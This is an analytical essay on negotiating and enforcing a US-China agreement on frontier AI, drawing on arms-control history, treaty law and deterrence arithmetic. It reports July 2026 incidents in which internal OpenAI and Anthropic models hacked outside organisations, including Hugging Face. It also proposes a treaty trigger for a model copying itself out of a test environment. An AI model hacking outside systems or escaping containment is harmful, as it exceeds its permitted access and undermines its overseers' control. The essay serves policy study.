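For AI, this suggests that a permanent limit would be the hardest kind to agree on. A two-year limit would be easier to sign, though each side would also lose less by cheating on it. SALT I was partly such a compromise. Its limits on missile launchers lasted only five years and let the Soviet Union keep more launchers than the United States. Congress accepted the limits but asked the president to seek equal numbers next time, which shows that a short deal can postpone a dispute over terms without settling it.

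Governments also hide the least they would accept, because revealing it would weaken their bargaining position. Outsiders therefore struggle to tell a government holding out for better terms from one that wants no deal at all.

Fearon argued that the theory explains the early Cold War arms competition better than the older view does. The test ban fits the theory only in part. In early 1963 the two sides were bargaining over the number of inspections, with the Soviets offering two or three a year and the Americans asking for more. But in July the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused even one, and compared American assurances that inspectors would not spy to a cat promising to eat the mice in a room but not the bacon. The conflict between inspections and secrecy explains that refusal at least as well as bargaining does.

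Governments negotiating over AI have another reason to wait, because their relative strength may change during the talks. If American officials expect their compute advantage to widen the US lead, and Chinese officials expect better domestic chips to narrow it, each side can hope for better terms next year.

The governments also disagreed about who should move first. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Around the same time, a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV demanded that the United States first prove that any rules bind its own companies. The think tank thought the United States had mostly met this demand, because state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI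 and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

### Rival agencies and secret evidence

Officials have to agree among themselves before they can bargain with another country. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the US-China dialogue, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that the people who know how to test frontier models are mostly not the people who can make decisions about them.

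In Washington, CAISI has the most testing expertise but no power over companies, which cooperate with it voluntarily. In April 2026, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because Burns had worked for Anthropic. The national cyber director's office has tried to become the lead agency on frontier models, and the National Security Agency will insist on a major role. The Treasury leads the talks with China but has few staff working on them.

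Beijing has a similar problem. The Cyberspace Administration regulates online content and algorithms, the industry ministry sets technical standards, and the planning commission oversees infrastructure, but no agency specialises in the risks of frontier models. The foreign ministry can negotiate but can't direct the others. CAISI's nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that doesn't itself test models. An American proposal for a threshold might therefore have to pass through half a dozen Chinese offices before anyone is allowed to answer it, and a Chinese proposal would face the same difficulty in Washington.

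Secrecy also slows negotiating and updating rules. The American order of June 2026 created a classified benchmark to determine which models have hacking abilities dangerous enough to need government evaluation. American negotiators can't easily propose it as a shared threshold, because they would have to show it to China. Chinese researchers have argued that a serious safety assessment requires access to the model, which American officials can easily interpret as a request for American technology.

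Companies keep secrets from the public in their own countries as well as from foreign governments. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That concern is fair, but the redactions also prevent foreign officials from examining the basis for the report's conclusion.

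Asia Society expects the US-China dialogue to need at least one to two years of work before it produces technical channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures. Anything that doubles every four months would grow 8 to 64 times in one to two years. Asia Society says the 2024 Geneva channel ended mainly because it was staffed with generalists from the White House, the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, who lacked both the expertise and the authority to build on it. Better staffing might have helped, but the new administration could have dropped the channel anyway.

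### Preparing the text before a crisis

The 10 days in Moscow built on years of earlier work. In 1958, scientists from both sides had spent two months working out how to detect nuclear tests. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961, and their governments had presented a draft treaty in August 1962. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, both superpowers wanted to ease tensions, and a treaty text was nearly ready.

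The Chernobyl accident led to an even faster agreement. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion. The drafters could build on guidelines the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued in 1985. At today's four-month doubling time, six months would bring less than threefold growth.

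AI has had incidents too, though none nearly as bad. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations. The Center for American Progress thought the incidents had made leaders in both countries more willing to talk, and urged American officials to open the September dialogue with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in. Later that month the two governments agreed on the incident channel. The timing is consistent with the incidents having prompted the agreement, but the governments had already planned a dialogue in May, so the incidents were probably not the only cause.

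Methods prepared in advance can prove inadequate before anyone uses them. Within months of the 1958 conference, data from new American tests suggested that small underground explosions were harder to detect than the experts had thought, and the negotiations became more difficult. AI tests would become outdated sooner, so governments would have to pay a joint team to keep replacing them, perhaps for years, even with no treaty expected soon.

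Waiting for a crisis to supply the political will is also dangerous. The crisis has to frighten leaders without ruining their countries. It may also make agreement harder if governments blame each other. A text that is quick to agree on may leave out the hardest part. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but testing continued underground for three more decades. By removing the most visible harm, the treaty also weakened public pressure for a complete ban.

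### Interim steps, triggers and a slower pace

Governments can also act while they are still negotiating. From late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for nearly three years without a treaty. Any of them could end the pause at any time. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States resumed underground testing the same month. The following year the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, a record.

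The Center for American Progress proposed more modest steps for September, including an emergency line, a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, a working group with a date for its next meeting, and a promise to publish research on keeping AI under control. The September lists contain the emergency line and a month for the next exchange, but not the definition or the promise to publish. Definitions take longer to agree on because they affect who will have to do what.

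States can also agree in advance on how to respond to a particular event, so that they don't have to negotiate when it happens. The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but raised the limit to 16 if Japan or Italy hadn't accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused, so the higher limit applied without another conference. An AI agreement could require that if a model copies itself out of a test environment, its developer suspends the model's release and experts from both countries meet within 72 hours.

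States can more easily accept such a duty when neither side knows whose model will trigger it first. But American developers are ahead, so they would probably expect to reach most capability triggers before their Chinese rivals, and Washington would bargain with that in mind. Developers may also run fewer tests for a trigger event if finding one stops a release. If abilities are becoming harder to measure, as METR thinks, a trigger tied to a test score is less reliable than one tied to an event such as a model's escape.

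Slowing development would help more than faster diplomacy could. Lengthening the doubling time from four months to eight cuts growth during a three-year negotiation from 512 times to about 23 times. Shortening the negotiation to 18 months at the old pace has the same effect. One proposal, from Anthropic's Dario Amodei in November 2026, includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next. But states would have to negotiate a mutual slowdown too.

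AI progress may be speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. At twice the pace, AI would change as much during a one-year negotiation as it previously did during a two-year one.

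### Treaty, executive agreement or declaration

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of 100 can block it. The Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19, but Kennedy first had to win over the military by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. In 1999 the Senate rejected a complete test ban by 51 votes to 48. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties. It usually meets every two months and is very unlikely to defy the leadership, so the US is the main source of delay.

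Presidents have used several other forms:

| Form | American approval needed | Example | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | New START, a limit on nuclear weapons: signed April 2010, in force February 2011 | It expired in February 2026 |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each house | SALT I launcher limits: signed May 1972, in force October 1972 | They expired after five years |
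| Executive agreement | The president alone | Paris climate agreement: adopted December 2015, in force November 2016 | The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026 |
| Parallel declarations | A statement from each leader | Nuclear cuts by Bush and Gorbachev: announced eight days apart in 1991 | Neither country had a legal duty to continue |

Faster forms of agreement are generally easier to abandon, because a president can undo what a predecessor did alone, and China has reason to take note of this. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring frontier AI developers to share test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term.

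A treaty is not always more secure than an executive agreement, though. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002 by giving six months' notice, without asking the Senate. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement never went to the Senate. It took effect the day representatives of the US and Soviet navies signed it, and it remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved. It probably lasted because it required little of either navy and helped both every year. An executive agreement is therefore a sensible choice for coordination that requires little of states, such as an incident channel.

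A limit on developers is different because it has to bind private companies. Signing an executive agreement doesn't give a president new power over Anthropic or OpenAI. Unless an existing law allows the government to stop a training run or a release, Congress would have to pass one. A 1961 law also requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that limits American armaments in a militarily significant way, and lawyers could argue for years about whether a frontier model counts as an armament. A single bill that approved the agreement and granted the necessary powers would settle both questions without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs.

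### Changing the rules after signature

Governments will soon need to change any AI agreement they sign. Under an ordinary treaty, each country has to ratify the change, and sometimes that never happens. Governments adopted amendments to a 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but none took effect because too few countries formally accepted them.

Under its replacement, agreed in 1974, a technical amendment instead takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the member countries, or countries with at least half the world's merchant tonnage, object in time. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure, called tacit acceptance, to introduce a security code for ships and ports. They adopted it in December 2002, and it took effect in July 2004.

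The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a fast procedure and a slow one. Members can adjust the timetable for a chemical that the protocol already covers, and the adjustment binds all of them six months after they receive formal notice. To add a new chemical, they need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In June 1990 they did both at the same meeting. The adjustment, which replaced a 50% cut in the main ozone-depleting chemicals with a complete phase-out by 2000, took effect in March 1991. The amendment took effect in August 1992, 17 months later. (The protocol's trade rules also gave other countries a reason to join.)

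The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a simplified procedure for changing its schedules, the lists of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Members agreed to add Novichok agents to the schedules in November 2019, and the change took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. At four months per doubling, AI would go through nearly seven doublings in that time.

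The delay did less damage than it might have, because the convention already banned every toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not the schedules named it. Using Novichok in Salisbury was therefore a violation. An AI agreement could similarly ban a harm in general terms, such as releasing a model that gives a novice working help with a pandemic pathogen, and set out the tests developers must run in a list that can be updated. If a new jailbreak got past the listed tests, releasing such a model would still be illegal. This ban would be harder to apply than the chemical one, however, because a poison usually leaves evidence of its purpose, whereas governments could argue for months about whether a model's help would have worked.

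The European Union, by contrast, delayed some of its rules. The high-risk duties in its AI Act, which cover systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed were late, so the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date. It moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. It also banned apps that create fake nude images, so a quick procedure can tighten rules as well as relax them.

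### Who loses control when rules change quickly

National legislatures lose the most control when a treaty's rules can change without their vote. When the US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, it accepted in advance adjustments that it would never vote on. American courts have been wary of such later changes. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that a later decision by the protocol's members, on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, wasn't law that courts could enforce.

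A government can also lose control of the rules to other governments. If the members of the Montreal Protocol can't agree on an adjustment, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries can impose one, though in practice they have decided by consensus. Under tacit acceptance, a government can usually opt out by objecting before a deadline, but a small ministry that misses the deadline is bound. In the European Union, a qualified majority of member governments, together with the European Parliament, can change the AI Act for everyone. The European Commission can update the Act's compute threshold on its own unless the member governments or Parliament object within a few months.

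In an agreement between only the United States and China, neither country could outvote the other, but their officials could still change it without asking legislators. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, had a joint commission that could change technical procedures without new ratification, as long as it didn't affect either side's substantive rights or duties. That boundary is hard to draw for AI. Replacing leaked test questions is a technical change, but lowering a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP may be a substantive one, because it could bring dozens more companies under the rule.

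One solution is for legislators to approve limits on the officials' power at the start. The agreement could allow a joint commission to replace tests freely and to move the compute threshold by up to a factor of ten. Changes beyond those limits would go back to legislators for approval. At the rate cited earlier, a tenfold reduction in the threshold would offset efficiency gains for a little over two years.

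The commission could still deadlock, because every revision gives each side another chance to hold out. The agreement could prevent this by lowering the threshold automatically, for example by half every eight months, unless both governments agreed to a different schedule. Neither could then keep an outdated threshold in place by refusing to meet. But if efficiency improved more slowly than expected, the automatic cuts would cover harmless models, and a government whose rival had more of these models might be slow to agree to a new schedule.

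## Responding to violations across borders

Finding a forbidden training run doesn't stop it. Other governments still have to make the violator stop, or make the violation so costly that nobody wants to repeat it. Without a world police force, they rely on other means:

- Reciprocity: they stop keeping the agreement too.
- Loss of benefits: they withdraw what the agreement gave the violator, such as fuel or technology.
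- Reputation: they become warier of making other deals with it.
- Sanctions: they restrict its trade, its banks or its officials' travel.
- Force: they attack or sabotage what it has built.

All of these put pressure on governments, but private companies build most frontier models. Each government therefore also needs national laws that make its own companies comply.

### How large a penalty has to be

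Let p be the chance that other states detect a breach, and e the chance that they then impose a penalty. G is what the violator gains if it gets away with the breach, and S is what the penalty costs it. Suppose also that a penalty wipes out the gain. A breach doesn't pay when

p × e × S ≥ (1 − p × e) × G

The left side is the expected cost of the penalty, and the right side is the expected gain.

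| Chance of detection (p) | Chance that a penalty follows (e) | Smallest penalty that deters | The same, if the violator keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 times the gain | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 times | 4 times |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 4 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 9 times | 10 times |

The last column is often more realistic for AI, because a state that has trained a forbidden model can keep a copy even if other states restrict its trade.

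Better inspections deter breaches only up to a point. If states detect every breach but punish only one in five, the penalty has to be four times the gain to deter a breach. If they detect only half of all breaches but punish half of those they detect, three times the gain is enough. Negotiators who have good inspections but no agreed response should probably work on the response next.

The penalty has to match what the violator gains, which may be much more or less than the harm it does to others. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates this with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. The threat of two rounds of punishment can sustain a 5% cut. But as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, and even permanent punishment can't sustain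 a cut of more than about 37%. A limit on frontier AI could have the same problem, because the more it restricts developers, the more a violator stands to gain.

### Whether treaties need penalties

The broadest study of whether treaties work was led by Steven Hoffman of York University in 2022. His team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime issues had no measurable effect overall.

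Among treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, possibly because repressive governments got diplomatic credit for signing it and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

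This result counts against AI proposals that cover inspections in detail but penalties only briefly. But the review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Governments also choose which treaties get penalties, and they may choose the ones they already care about most. The review therefore doesn't show how much a penalty would add to a deal between the United States and China.

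In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their agreements. Their reasons are that governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, officials follow rules out of habit, and recalculating the costs and benefits of every obligation would take too much time. They attribute most violations to ambiguous text, a lack of capacity to comply, or changed social or economic conditions. They therefore recommend consultation and technical help rather than sanctions, which they consider costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

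They still think breaches have consequences. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system with no treaty in force, the United States would have responded with a system of its own or some other limited move. Building the same system in violation of the 1972 treaty would have damaged all aspects of the relationship for years.

Downs and colleagues reply that compliance is high mainly because most treaties require little of states. In their analogy, a school board member cuts an orchestra's rehearsals and is pleased to hear no more wrong notes than before, but the orchestra has switched to easier music. SALT II, the American-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, for example, reduced missile launchers but allowed the two arsenals to grow by 50 to 70%.

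The Washington Naval Treaty required more of states, and they cheated more. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20%. Spies could count the ships in a foreign yard but were evidently worse at estimating their weight. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew about or suspected.

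Downs and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which demanded a great deal but had no formal penalties. They doubt it is a good model, because the Soviet political system was changing so much that the Soviet Union might have disarmed to some extent anyway.

For AI, the two views suit different commitments. A government that reports an incident late may have heard about it late, and punishing the delay would discourage the next report. A cap on training compute is much more tempting to break, so Downs and colleagues' argument applies to it more strongly. Even under a cap, some breaches will be mistakes, for example when a company miscounts its FLOP or loses track of a few hundred chips. The response to a first breach should therefore leave time for an explanation.

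### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 but didn't admit inspectors under a full safeguards agreement until 1992. The inspectors soon found signs that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993 North Korea announced it would leave the treaty, but it suspended the decision in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two civilian power reactors.

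That deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel shipments, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again. It tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days later.

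Inspectors found a discrepancy in North Korea's plutonium declaration 14 years before its first nuclear test, so the main failure was in the response. An attack on the country's reactor could have led North Korea to shell Seoul, and China, its main trading partner, feared that strong sanctions would make the country collapse. The toughest sanctions came in 2016 and 2017, when North Korea already had a nuclear arsenal. The promise of benefits did keep the plutonium programme frozen for eight years. States would have far less time to argue about penalties after a breach of an AI agreement.

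The nuclear deal with Iran failed because one of the states enforcing it withdrew. In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that it was staying within the main limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, objecting that the limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover missiles. European governments wanted to keep trading with Iran, but most large companies left because they couldn't risk losing access to American banks. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, exceeded its permitted uranium stockpile in July 2019, and by April 2021 was enriching to 60%, not far below weapons grade. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear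 sites.

A threat of punishment works only if compliance brings safety from it. Let r be the chance that a state suffers the penalty even though it complies. The condition becomes

(p × e − r) × S ≥ (1 − p × e) × G

At p = 0.8 and e = 0.5, a penalty of 1.5 times the gain is enough to deter cheating if r is zero, but the penalty has to be 3 times the gain if r is 0.2. Once r reaches 0.4, the state is at least as likely to be penalized for complying as for cheating, so no penalty deters it, however large.

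Chinese negotiators can therefore reasonably ask what would protect them from the next American president. That concern conflicts with the case for offering China only concessions that Washington can reverse, such as rented compute. A concession that Washington can easily withdraw after a Chinese breach is also easy to withdraw without one. Requiring a neutral party to confirm a breach before Washington withdraws anything would reduce the problem, if both sides trusted that party.

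### When an agreement survives sudden defection

Even without sanctions, a state that breaks an agreement loses the other side's restraint. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out when that loss alone is enough. Two powers have an agreement that keeps the balance between them and avoids the major risks, and its value to each is set at 1. Winning a race is worth U(W). Losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If one side defects, the other finds out and starts racing too. The agreement is stable when

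U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the chance that the side that defected first wins if there is no catastrophe.

Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Defecting first is then worthwhile only if the defector has at least a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%, which even a short head start might provide. With winning still worth 2, a 33% chance of catastrophe would raise the threshold again to about 75%.

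The same condition gives the level of danger at which defection never pays, even for a state that is certain to win. This happens when P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W), or one in three if winning is worth 1.5. (The paper prints the threshold as 1/U(W), which doesn't follow from its own condition. For prizes worth more than 2, the printed version makes agreements look safer than they are.)

Treating defeat as equal to catastrophe also makes the agreement look more attractive than it is, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, since most governments would rather lose to a rival than see everyone destroyed. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% falls to about 68%. A country that is already well ahead may not want to join. With an 80% chance of winning, a prize of 1.5 and a 10% risk, racing is worth 1.08, slightly more than the agreement. The weaker side would then have to offer a concession.

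Aarne and Petrie think that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable than ones in which the chips themselves block forbidden work. Under verification, inspectors only watch what chips do, so a state that catches its rival cheating can start its own forbidden run the same day, and the first defector's odds stay near 50%. If the chips block forbidden work, a state that gets around this restriction may be racing while its rival's chips are still restricted. But once a verification agreement breaks down, both sides have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a very fast race.

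The result depends on quick detection, as restraint under repeated play does. It also assumes that the victim responds at once, and the American reaction to Japan's cruisers is a reason to doubt that it will.

### Withholding chips, computing and trade

Denying a violator chips is an obvious penalty, because training needs them and few companies make them, but it works slowly. If a country's stock of chips would otherwise double in a year, cutting off all new supplies halves what it would have by the end of that year but doesn't reduce what it has today. A country can also stockpile chips before it cheats. Cutting off rented computing works within minutes, but it only affects work that the violator runs in other people's data centres.

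The penalty is also uneven between the two main powers. The United States already bans sales of the best chips to China, so it would have to sell China more before it could make a stronger threat to cut off supply. The United States itself faces almost no such threat, because China doesn't supply American developers with advanced chips, and the governments of Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose companies dominate production, depend on American protection. Chip denial would work best against smaller members of an agreement, which have no chip industry of their own.

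China's best equivalent is its control of rare earths, metals used in many magnets and motors. It restricted exports in April 2025, and the next month Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it ran short of magnets. So each country can hurt the other, though China's penalty would hit carmakers rather than AI developers.

Tariffs are easier to scale up and down, but they hurt the country that imposes them. In April 2025, American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125%. On 12 May the two governments agreed to cut both by 115 percentage points. After that, a rival may expect any large tariff to be brief. Both governments also use tariffs in disputes unrelated to AI, so an agreement would have to reserve a specific penalty for breaches. Otherwise companies and officials couldn't tell a response to a violation from ordinary bargaining.

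The World Trade Organization tried to make penalties more automatic. Under the older trade rules, a country could block a ruling against it, and members authorised retaliation only once. Since 1995, a ruling has taken effect unless every member votes to reject it, including the country that won. Downs and colleagues see this change as evidence that deeper cooperation needs stronger enforcement. But even an automatic procedure needs its most powerful members to keep it running. In December 2019 the organisation's appeals body stopped hearing cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. Losing countries could then avoid a final ruling by appealing to a body that didn't function.

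### Penalties built into chips

The chip licences described earlier could apply a penalty without waiting for a vote, because a chip would stop working unless somebody renewed its licence. Another design locks a chip to a region by making it confirm that it is close enough to an approved server. Licences could also solve what Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem", in which a government reports that some chips have disappeared and its rival suspects a secret data centre. If the parties can refuse licences to those chips, the rival has less reason to worry.

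The difficulty is deciding who signs. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a signature from any one of several major states, so that chips stop working only if all of them refuse. This protects users from abuse by one government, but it also means that the United States or China could keep its own chips running after breaching the agreement. If both had to sign, each could shut down the other's AI industry, and neither is likely to accept that. It might be better to let chips always run small jobs and approved models, and to require both signatures only for large training runs. A dispute would then halt new frontier training but leave hospitals and banks with the AI they already use.

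### Threatened sabotage

Some writers expect states to use force whether or not they have an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that any great power would try to stop a rival from building a superintelligence that could dominate it. Each would threaten to disable the other's project, starting with covert interference in training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a similar regime as a possible default, but one that would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it.

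Critics doubt that states would know when to strike. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, points out that AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* likewise finds that the current proposal doesn't meet the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line.

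Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors, is a red line. They add that a vague threat can still work, since nobody has tested exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response. The argument is reasonable in principle, but AI already does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so a foreign intelligence agency would have to judge from outside when AI had gone from doing most of the research to doing all of it.

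Analysts also disagree about whether sabotage would succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it could, because huge data centres give off too much heat to hide easily, most laboratories have lax security, and chip supply chains are fragile. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The best-known precedent is the Stuxnet worm, which destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, though Iran replaced them within months.

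Another objection is that sabotage may not penalize the violator enough. A state whose project is sabotaged loses little more than it would by giving the project up. In the deterrence condition, sabotage cancels G but adds only a small S, such as the money already spent. If S is half of G, then p × e must be at least two-thirds, so the violator must expect at least a two-thirds chance that the attack happens and works. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and doing so would reveal its intentions.

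The strongest reason for caution about sabotage is the risk of escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, which might deter states from carrying out sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if laboratories became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only option left. Mazarr proposes roughly the opposite of MAIM, in which the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and invest in making their own societies more resilient.

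Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. That seems right, and it suggests a use for Mazarr's promise inside an agreement. Each side could promise not to sabotage the other's AI projects as long as inspectors confirmed that those projects were within the agreed limits. The agreement would supply the red line that MAIM lacks, and a violator would lose its protection from sabotage. Carrying out an attack would still be dangerous.

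### Penalising a country with a veto

The American and Chinese vetoes rule out Security Council sanctions against either country. A veto can also block the Council from backing a court ruling. In June 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. When Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance that October, the United States vetoed the resolution.

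The Iran nuclear deal included a way around the Security Council veto. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so a permanent member couldn't use its veto to stop them from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later despite Russian and Chinese objections. But the method works only if a state has accepted the penalty in advance, and neither the United States nor China is likely to agree to such an arrangement.

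States can also act without the Council. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and vetoed a resolution against the invasion, the United States, the European Union and others froze around $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut off many exports to the country. Russia kept fighting despite these very large penalties. A coalition penalizing the United States or China would have more to lose, since most countries trade heavily with both.

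In practice, each of the two powers could be reliably penalised only by the other. The most credible penalties take effect when one side stops doing something. If access to rented compute or permission for large training runs expires every three months, a government can respond to a breach by not renewing it. The government can do this without a vote or allies, and can renew the access or permission once the violator has accepted extra inspections.

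### Making companies comply

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to make the banned activities crimes under its own law, so the ban applies to companies and individuals as well as governments. An AI agreement would need a similar requirement, and each member would need a regulator that could inspect developers and stop a training run.

The deterrence condition also applies to companies. California's law on frontier AI allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. At p = 0.8 and e = 0.5, that deters a company only if breaking the rule would earn it less than about $670,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. The European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, enough to deter a violation that would earn it up to $1 billion. Being first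 to release a much stronger model could be worth more than that, so a regulator also needs the power to block the release or hold executives personally responsible.

China can act against a company quickly when its leaders want to. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing firm Didi listed its shares in New York, the Cyberspace Administration of China ordered app stores to remove its app, and a year later fined the company about $1.2 billion. American companies can challenge a regulator in independent courts, which makes enforcement slower but easier for foreigners to follow. When China issues an order, outsiders may not be able to tell whether officials apply the same rule to a favoured laboratory.

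National law does not help if the government itself runs the forbidden project or quietly encourages it, and the other side may not be able to tell whether a company acted alone. An agreement could avoid disputes over this by giving a government, say, 14 days after learning of a breach by one of its companies to halt the work and let inspectors confirm that it had stopped. If the government missed the deadline, the breach would count as its own. A large cluster could finish a forbidden run within about a month, so even two weeks would be generous, and the company would have to suspend the run while officials investigated.

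## Countries outside the agreement

A company that has to suspend a training run at home may try to finish it in a holdout, a country that never signed the agreement and isn't bound by it. Adding members leaves such companies fewer places to go, but it also makes an agreement slower to negotiate and easier to block.

### The case for two members and the case for many

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. In an agreement between the two, each government would also have only one other to negotiate with and monitor.

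Other countries can join an agreement later. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other governments then won stronger promises on civilian nuclear energy and disarmament. France and China, which both had nuclear weapons, joined only in 1992, 22 years after the treaty took effect.

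Even a limit on compute agreed by only two powers would need help from Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, where most of the key chip suppliers are based. Beijing claims Taiwan and would object to its signing a treaty, but Taiwan could make a parallel promise instead. It endorsed the principles of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, in a separate joint statement.

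The main argument for wide membership is that developers could otherwise move dangerous work to countries outside the agreement. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, which could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, would need only 2% of that power. The US government has some control over this site because the chips are American, but it would have less control over sites in a country that bought its chips from another supplier.

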